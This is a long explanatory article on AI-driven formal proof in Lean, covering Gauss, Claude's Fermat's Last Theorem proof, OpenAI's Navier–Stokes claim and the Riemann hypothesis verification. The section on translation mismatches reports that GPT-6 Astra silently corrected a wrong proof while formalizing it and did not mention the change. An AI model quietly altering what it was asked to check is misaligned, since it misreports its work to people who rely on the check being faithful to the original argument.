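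Volunteers had finished the weak form by April 2024. That month, Kontorovich (2024) wrote in *Update* that the strong form would require much more material from complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers) and now seemed too much of a detour. He had just learned that somebody had already proved it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in about 5,000 lines. Song and Yao (2024) published that proof in May as *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*. When Song offered to help the Lean project in February 2025, Kontorovich asked for a proof of the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, a result in complex analysis that was holding up work on the strong form.

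Progress was slow because most volunteers had only a few hours at weekends. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a workshop for 57 young researchers in June 2025 sped up the work. In its second week, participants worked on the remaining goals eight hours a day for five days, and Kontorovich then added the last step. This apparently completed the medium form, about 18 months after the challenge.

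### Gauss and the strong form

Math, Inc., an American start-up, announced in September 2025 that its AI agent Gauss had produced a Lean proof of the strong form of the Prime Number Theorem. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a long task by using tools and reacting to the results. According to Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions.

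Mathematicians at the company wrote a blueprint, and Gauss translated its lemmas into Lean and tried to prove them. When it failed, it reported whether the likely cause was a mistranslated lemma, too big a step, or an error in the prose. A person then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate lemmas. Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, describes one statement about an antiderivative that needed a network of extra lemmas. People also checked that the most important Lean statements matched the blueprint.

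Adam Topaz, another participant in the discussion, said that calling the blueprint "high level" was generous, because mathematicians would leave most of its lemmas implicit in a prose proof. Poiroux agreed that it was dense, but said that Gauss could take larger steps as the work approached the main theorem.

Gauss wrote four of the project's seven main files, covering complex analysis, the zeta function (whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of primes) and a region where that function has no zeros. The other three came from the volunteers' project. Math, Inc. changed some statements in them to suit the strong form and had Gauss repair the proofs. The company said it had not trained Gauss on the volunteers' code.

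### An apparent speed-up of 26 times

In the same discussion, Jason Rute noted that Math, Inc. had contrasted Gauss's three weeks with about 18 months for the original project. The ratio of those times, about 26 to 1, is not a valid measure of how much AI speeds up formalization.

The volunteers spent their 18 months on the weak and medium forms and set the strong form aside, while Gauss started from what they had built. A fair comparison would require knowing how long people would have taken to get from the medium form to the strong one, which nobody measured. Gauss may even have achieved more on this part of the work than the ratio indicates, because it proved the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which had held up the volunteers.

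The figure also compares elapsed time, although the volunteers worked part-time. If each gave four hours a week, that would be 312 hours over 78 weeks, or about eight full-time weeks, and the ratio would fall from 26 to 2.6. The workshop had already shown how much elapsed time could shrink without Gauss when people worked on the theorem full-time. Likewise, the three weeks don't measure how many hours the company's mathematicians spent on the blueprint or how much computing Gauss used.

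The volunteers were also learning as they went. Rute pointed out that many were not Lean experts, and that the specialists who had proved the theorem in other proof assistants had probably worked faster. By the time Gauss began, the Isabelle proof had already shown one way to prove the strong form.

Gauss still produced a very large amount of correct Lean in three weeks. Math, Inc. claimed that such agents, with expert guidance, could condense "many months or years" of work into a few weeks. Kontorovich called the result a great achievement with many caveats. The result shows that Gauss could fill in much of a detailed plan, but not how long the whole job would have taken without the plan or the volunteers' code.

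### Sphere packing

A later project, on sphere packing, allows a better comparison because people had estimated how long the rest of the same job would take. The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016 and, with four colleagues, for 24 dimensions soon afterwards. She received a Fields Medal in 2022.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, started a project to put the eight-dimensional proof into Lean. With several colleagues, they wrote a blueprint and supplied definitions that Mathlib lacked, including those of sphere packings and modular forms (highly symmetric functions on which the proof depends). Math, Inc. joined in November 2025 and used an earlier version of Gauss to prove some of the lemmas. An improved version proved the rest in five days, work the human team had expected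 to take another six months with existing tools.

Both figures in this ratio cover the same remaining work, but one is a forecast. Formalizers can easily misjudge how long unproved lemmas will take, and the six-month estimate assumed that the team would continue at its usual pace. The ratio also covers only the final stage, after people had chosen the definitions and divided up the proof. Lichtman (2026), in *Scaling up autoformalization*, says that Gauss "assisted" the team in dimension 8.

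Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof without a human blueprint. Auguste Poiroux, one of the company's founders, told Scientific American that Gauss received the paper and "nothing else". The output was around 120,000 lines, according to the magazine's article *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. The work took two weeks according to the company's announcement, but one week according to Lichtman's abstract. The 24-dimensional proof uses techniques similar to the eight-dimensional one, so Gauss could probably reuse many of the earlier definitions and lemmas. Even so, people no longer had to split the proof into steps, which had been their main contribution to formalizing the prime number theorem five months earlier.

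The human team had mixed feelings. Hariharan said that Math, Inc. had stopped communicating after sharing its first results, and that his group did not know whether the company was still working on the problem. The group had planned to use part of the project for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux said that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work with the project at the same time, and had not fully thought through the consequences. The two groups now work together.

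### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long and drew on many areas of modern mathematics. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalize a proof in Lean. The blueprint for the project's first phase is 86 pages long.

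When Gauss finished formalizing the prime number theorem in September 2025, Rute did not think the approach would extend to Fermat's Last Theorem. He had counted only about 30 definitions in Gauss's code, all basic, and a formal proof of Fermat would need many difficult ones. He also joked that Jared Lichtman, the mathematician who had guided Gauss, would have to learn the proof. Buzzard said he would be "elated" if a company formalized Fermat's Last Theorem before he did.

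A year later, on 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days. Dozens of copies working together proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The code has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The model, an internal one roughly comparable to the public Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens, or about 200,000 per theorem.

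Anthropic's early attempts failed because the copies lost track of one another's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. It maintains a graph of theorem statements, much like a blueprint, so that each copy can see what to prove next. It also stores a prose description of every statement, which helps the copies find and reuse one another's results, and keeps statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean can process them faster. Humans gave only occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

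Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) reports that Claude also adapted files from Buzzard's project. But it had to develop large areas of theory that Mathlib lacked, which answers Rute's doubt about definitions more directly than sphere packing did.

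Comparing 11 days with the years people expected would suggest another very large speed-up, but the comparison has some of the same flaws. Buzzard's team is formalizing a different proof. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he has been following a more modern argument, while Anthropic's proof uses the 1990s approach. The theorem now has a Lean proof, but Buzzard's project has not reached its own goal.

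Smaller results may take much less computing than six billion tokens. Anthropic's researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### What the kernel guarantees

Kontorovich explains the value of formal proof with an imaginary AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 papers to find the wrong one. He would rather have ten papers a year with Lean proofs, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to confirm their meaning.

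Wiles's own proof first contained the kind of error that formalization can prevent. He announced it in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. If the proof had been written in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the incomplete argument without anyone having to find the gap by reading.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and the difficulty varies a lot. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a separate program confirmed that Anthropic had proved Mathlib's own version of it. For the sphere-packing theorem, a reader also has to check how the project defines the density of a packing.

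Definitions can cause unexpected problems. A function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. Mathlib must also give the zeta function a value at 1, where it is normally undefined. If that value had been 0, the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false in Lean for a reason unrelated to the actual problem. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote the definition, worked out that the value is not 0.

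Mistakes in intermediate lemmas only waste effort, as with Aristotle. Rute gave the example of 1/2 < 1, which Lean may interpret using whole-number division, where 1/2 is 0. The statement would then be true but useless in a proof about fractions. Poiroux confirmed that Gauss had made such errors a few times. A prover can also expose faulty lemmas. When Kontorovich tried AlphaProof on the prime number project, it disproved many of the lemmas he had written, and he could usually see which assumption he had left out.

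Christian Szegedy, who led the development of Gauss, told Kontorovich that wrong statements and definitions do not matter much in the long run, because mathematicians will find and correct the ones they use and nobody will build on the others. Kontorovich agrees that errors in mathematics often get corrected, but he still holds himself responsible for every formal statement he relies on. His caution seems right for a result that people want to use now, since a later correction does not protect its first users.

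The checker can also have faults. Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel briefly accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Such bugs are rare, and independent checkers can catch them, so they are a reason to check important proofs with more than one program rather than to go back to relying on human readers alone.

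### Complaints about machine-written code

Lean users examined Gauss's prime number code within hours of its release and found much to criticise. Matthew Ballard remarked on its "monster proof bodies". David Renshaw ran a tool that looks for shorter proofs and found one lemma that duplicated another and two that followed trivially from results in Mathlib. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for the two Lean keywords that people use to group related ideas and found neither. Wrenna Robson called the code ugly and so badly organised that it was nearly useless in itself.

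These complaints are about reuse, since nobody disputed that the theorem was proved. When people formalize a proof for Mathlib, they state lemmas generally enough to help with later theorems and choose definitions that fit the rest of the library. A proof can pass the kernel without any of this. Code also needs maintenance because Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and Kim Morrison found that one of Gauss's files already failed with newer versions. Morrison considered the ability to repair such failures essential for any system meant to have a place in the wider Lean community.

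Some replies in the discussion were optimistic. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, a software engineer, said that language models write flat, repetitive code by default but follow a project's standards when someone gives them written instructions. Robson thought training could fix the problem. Ballard expected people to keep designing the main concepts while AI filled in the proofs.

Math, Inc. used Gauss to clean up its sphere-packing code automatically, cutting it from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. The company still says that organising and maintaining machine-written proofs is harder than producing them. Other groups are working on the same problem. For example, Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a library in which automated workers receive requests to tidy code, generalise lemmas or split long proofs.

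For some purposes, these complaints matter little. Kontorovich did not care that one of AlphaProof's proofs was almost incomprehensible, because he already knew why the lemma was true and only wanted to move on. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* describes a project that aims to formalize the long numerical calculations in number theory papers and openly puts automation and scale ahead of elegance and conceptual understanding. People rarely learn much from reading such calculations, but a single mistake in them can ruin a paper.

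The argument over quality matters most for the Fermat proof. Its 13 million lines average about 430 per theorem, compared with roughly ten per definition or theorem in Mathlib, although some of this is boilerplate. Reading it all at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. Buzzard nevertheless said that such machine-written proofs were now "robust enough to be built upon". His evidence was the proof itself, in which Claude repeatedly used its own earlier results to prove harder ones. That is more than Gauss's critics had seen in 2025, but it is reuse within one project by the system that wrote the code, and a harder test is whether other people can use the results in different work.

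Kontorovich says he cannot even state most of the theorems that interest him in Lean, because Mathlib grows more slowly than mathematics does. He estimates that formalizing a new result takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as long as writing it up in prose, and expects mathematicians to switch to Lean when the two take equally long. In 2025 he thought that, with sustained help from AI, Mathlib could be large enough for many core areas in 5 to 10 years. Code written outside Mathlib speeds this up only if someone can turn it into general definitions and lemmas.

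### Correctness and understanding

People who formalize a proof themselves can learn something about the mathematics. During the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Commelin found a simpler substitute for one of the deep results in the proof, and Scholze said the work had helped him see why the argument worked. The prime number project gave dozens of volunteers practice in Lean. When an AI finishes the job in days, people lose most of these opportunities. Hariharan's group lost part of a planned thesis this way.

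Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields Medallist, warns more generally in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that mathematicians who rely on AI may lose direct experience of understanding mathematics. Anthropic also says a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow, although it thinks formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with the number of results AI produces.

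A journal has to decide whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and Kontorovich points out that Lean helps only with correctness. In the bottleneck formula, automatic formalization can therefore cut only part of h, the share of time spent on human checking.

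## Open problems that AI systems have solved, failed or claimed

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed an argument that mathematicians had accepted for three decades. An open problem has no such argument, so trust in a claimed solution depends on how well people have checked it. Judging the system's ability also requires knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

### Constructions that software can score

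AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for mathematical objects by rewriting computer programs. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, the program produces an object, and a second program scores it. The best programs then go into the model's next prompts. The method works only on problems where software can score the solutions.

One such problem is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for discs in a plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can verify the new arrangement by checking that none of its 175,528 pairs of balls overlap. Ruling out an arrangement of 594 would take a separate proof.

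AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard comparison is Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49 when applied twice.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems and reported that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The company chose the problems, but its figures include those where AlphaEvolve made no improvement.

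### Erdős problems and the literature

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved them. He listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and he had not known of these papers. Weil deleted the post.

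GPT-5's finds were still useful, because an old result can be hard to find when it is stated in different terms. But finding a proof in the literature is a different ability from inventing one, and a proof checker such as Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Anyone claiming a solution to an Erdős problem therefore has to search the literature as well as check the proof.

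By January 2026, according to Lean's website, people working with AI had produced proofs and Lean formalizations for previously unsolved Erdős problems. The best-known case is Problem 728. Kevin Barreto gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced an argument in prose, and to Harmonic's Aristotle, which produced the Lean proof. Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt.

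### How the proof of Problem 728 works

The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be at least some fixed fraction of n. Erdős and his co-authors asked whether infinitely many such triples exist in which a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n.

The question is trivial if taken literally. If b = n, both products equal a! × n!, and the excess is a, which is far larger than log n. People discussing the problem on Bloom's site had to work out what Erdős meant. The final theorem rules out the trivial case by requiring the excess to lie between two chosen multiples of log n, and shows that infinitely many examples remain.

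The proof considers only a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m, so a + b exceeds n by k. Cancelling factorials reduces the requirement to the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) dividing C(2m, m). This holds for m = 3 and k = 2, because 10 divides 20, but fails for m = 4 and k = 2, because 15 does not divide 70.

A theorem of Ernst Kummer explains the failure. The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries. So 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70, although it does divide 15.

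The task is therefore to find an m that produces enough carries for every prime at once. Primes larger than 2k meet this condition for any m. If such a prime p divides m + i, where i is at most k, the last digit of m in base p is p − i. That is more than half of p, so doubling it produces a carry. The same reasoning covers higher powers of p.

For smaller primes p, a typical m produces a carry in about half of its digits, which is usually enough. An m can fail only if it has unusually few carries, or if one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. A counting argument shows that such values are too rare to fill the range from M to 2M when M is large, so some m in that range works.

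Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas on related questions, so the proof applies known methods to a problem that had probably received little attention. Lean verified the proof, but people had to determine what the problem meant and whether the answer was new. This one success also can't show how often the systems succeed, because people who tried them on other problems had little reason to report failures.

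### Trials that count the failures

First Proof is a fixed set of ten questions that its organisers posted in February 2026, keeping their own proofs encrypted for about a week. In their preliminary tests, publicly available models had one attempt at each question and answered two of the ten correctly. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

Companies then tried stronger systems. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts it consulted accepted six of the ten solutions from its Aletheia system, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI first thought six of its internal model's proofs were probably right, then withdrew one. Its staff had also chosen among the model's attempts and relayed some suggestions from experts to it, so the remaining five do not measure what the model could do alone.

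A harder trial is the FrontierMath Erdős set, on which GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems within a fixed budget.

The largest count comes from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model on 6 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that they cover 372 groups of results and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors.

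| Trial | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | More than 50 | Improved on the best known result | About 20% |
| First Proof, public models | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| First Proof, Aletheia | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| FrontierMath Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups | 9.3% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, mainly because the problems differ so much. Every First Proof question had a short proof that its author already knew, while an open Erdős problem may have no short proof. OpenAI also chose its own 4,000 problems, and easier ones would have raised its rate.

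The definitions of success also differ, since OpenAI counts significant progress on a problem as well as full solutions. If only half of the 372 groups contained a solution, each to one problem, the rate would be 4.7%. If every group contained solutions to two problems, it would be 18.6%. Chance also matters in the smaller trials. The 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 68 runs from under 1% to about 10%, which includes OpenAI's figure.

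The three-hour average leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each group of results. Even then, a system that fails nine times in ten could be very productive if somebody can pick out the successes with little effort.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to describe moving fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

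∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law applied to each small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid keeps its volume. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

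The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force have no smooth solution that lasts forever. OpenAI claimed C and D. Since A covers only flows without a force, A and C could both be true. The result would therefore answer the official question but not whether a flow with no outside force can stop being smooth.

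A blow-up is easy to produce if the force f can also become infinite, because anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. Keeping f smooth is the hard part. A much simpler equation shows that a blow-up under a smooth force is possible in principle. Suppose a speed x starts at 0 and changes at the rate x² − x + 1, where 1 is a constant push and −x is friction. The x² term adds more to the growth as x increases, and x becomes infinite after about 2.4 units of time. Without that term, x would level off at 1. The corresponding term in a fluid only moves energy around and cannot create it, so a blow-up is far harder to arrange.

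OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. The vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the total energy finite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important an AI model has found, if it survives further scrutiny. The article predates the Riemann announcement in November.

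### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems. They launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium Problems, using a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can blow up.

The researchers also set some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and used its Codex system to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version.

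| | All problems | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 4.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Output tokens | 300 billion | 130 billion |
| Cost at GPT-6 Astra's public prices | $15 million | $6.5 million |

Willison estimated the $15 million, and the last figure applies the same price per token to Navier–Stokes alone. The internal model may cost more or less to run. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's Noam Brown called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, but said such costs tend to fall.

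The Navier–Stokes search used about 22 times as many tokens as Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Human decisions also affected the outcome, especially the decision to concentrate on this problem. OpenAI moved its agents away from the other Millennium Problems partway through, so its lack of solutions to them in September is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved them.

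### The dispute over credit

The agents' approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years studying how a smooth force could cause a blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, started working on it about a year before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that they used Anthropic's models and made slow progress until 15 August, when they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations.

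They announced that result the night before OpenAI published. They also posted Lean proofs that anyone could check (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress during the previous week and adopted their method (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

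OpenAI agrees that the rumour that prompted its effort concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it offered the pair a joint announcement once its own proof was complete. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

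The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI's Euler proof does not look like a copy, because it needs no outside force and Howlett reports Bubeck saying that it uses totally different means. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, but the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and may have learned the method from the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that such problems had become solvable.

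The episode also changed what mathematicians use Lean for. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes Lean proofs in this race as time-stamps that let people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster held back a further result because its Lean check had not finished.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI released a 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes (Science News, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) together with what it called Lean formalizations of the paper's results. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof had not checked the argument in OpenAI's paper.

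The first example of the problem uses the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of this fact that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. The Lean code compiled even though the proof it was supposed to check was wrong.

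They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's paper. One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The nearest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it adds up a different series. This makes the Lean result weaker, but the extra derivative need not weaken the final theorem, since smooth functions have derivatives of every order. The Lean proof also bounds the effect of pressure with a different formula and argument.

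Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper still needs the same review as any other. The need for review is a serious problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the result, because the paper is the version they can read.

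They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. Because this result covers all possible texts, it implies little about how often translations of particular papers will fail. Some mismatches are easy to find. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with its Lean version, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes.

### The Riemann hypothesis

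On 20 November Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The location of these zeros determines how evenly the primes are spread. If Riemann was right, the error in the estimate Li(x) for the number of primes up to x is at most a constant times √x × log x. With the constant set to 1 and x at 10^100, this bound is about 2 × 10^−48 of x. The strong form of the prime number theorem, with its constants also set to 1, gives a bound of one four-millionth of x.

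Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. The library has about 17 million lines, more than eight times the size of Mathlib. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the 250,000-page written version mentioned by several news outlets was a joke, for which Alpöge has apologised. He said that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that he should have cleaned it up.

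### How the Lean community checked it

The statement is the part that people have to read, and Mathlib already contained one. In essence it is

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line takes any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero. The third excludes the zeros at negative even numbers and s = 1, where Mathlib has to give the function an artificial value. Every remaining s must have real part 1/2. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this definition long before the proof appeared, so nobody had to trust a statement written by Alpöge or Claude.

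A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proved exactly that statement.

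Finally, they ran the exported proof through several checkers, including Lean's official kernel and programs that other groups wrote in different programming languages. Lean files can run code while they compile, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with a check. The export contains only data, which removes that danger. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

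Using several checkers guards against another kernel bug like the one in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that 17 million lines are too many for any person to take in, so this safeguard matters more here than for a short proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of his checks were still running on 22 November, including the official kernel's pass over the full export. The communities had already listed the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof, so they apparently relied on other people's runs. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*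 (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The library also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This version does not cover every function to which people have extended the hypothesis. The communities' certificate is for the original hypothesis, while Sutherland's checks include the generalized theorems.

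*The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes a physics graduate student who announced a possibly fatal flaw on the day of release and later claimed that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Singal reports that experts think the proof has held up. A successful objection would have to identify a fault in Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, or a fault that several independent checkers all missed.

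### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude supplied crucial steps. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about number systems with finitely many elements. To bound the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero M times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so N is at most d/M. The polynomial's derivatives at a point determine how many times over it is zero there.

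Whole numbers have no derivative that can do this job. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. The work took about six weeks, and the timeline in Alpöge's note ends on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis.

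He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". His is the only account of who did what, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and listed its shares on the stock market that same week. The division of credit is therefore much less certain than the theorem, whose proof outsiders have checked without relying on Anthropic.

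The result also differs from OpenAI's single-prompt manuscripts because an expert chose a promising route and worked with Claude for weeks. The proof is therefore evidence of what such a partnership can do, not of how often Claude would solve a famous problem by itself. Alpöge's note gives no failure rate.

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof in this form. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford University calling it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf.

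James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain of the proof, but regretted that it did not yet explain why the hypothesis is true. By Tao's list of stages, people have solved and verified the problem but have barely begun to explain and digest the solution. Rubinstein has posted a draft guide to the methods, and Alpöge has promised a proper account.

### The Clay Institute's position

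The Clay Institute has not accepted the proof as a prize solution. Its rules require a solution to be published in a suitable outlet, then undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. A Lean library posted on a personal website does not meet the publication requirement, even if proof checkers accept it.

As of early December, the institute had also not decided whether it could award the prize to Alpöge when so much of the proof came from Claude. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He called the announcement historic and expected understanding the proof to take time. OpenAI has avoided the question for Navier–Stokes by saying it does not intend to claim the prize.

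### Claims with less checking

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes. It claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's September result. If correct, it would disprove statement A, which OpenAI's proof does not do. But Hindustan Times reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released when the article appeared. The Lean communities' certificate for the Riemann hypothesis does not cover the Navier–Stokes paper.

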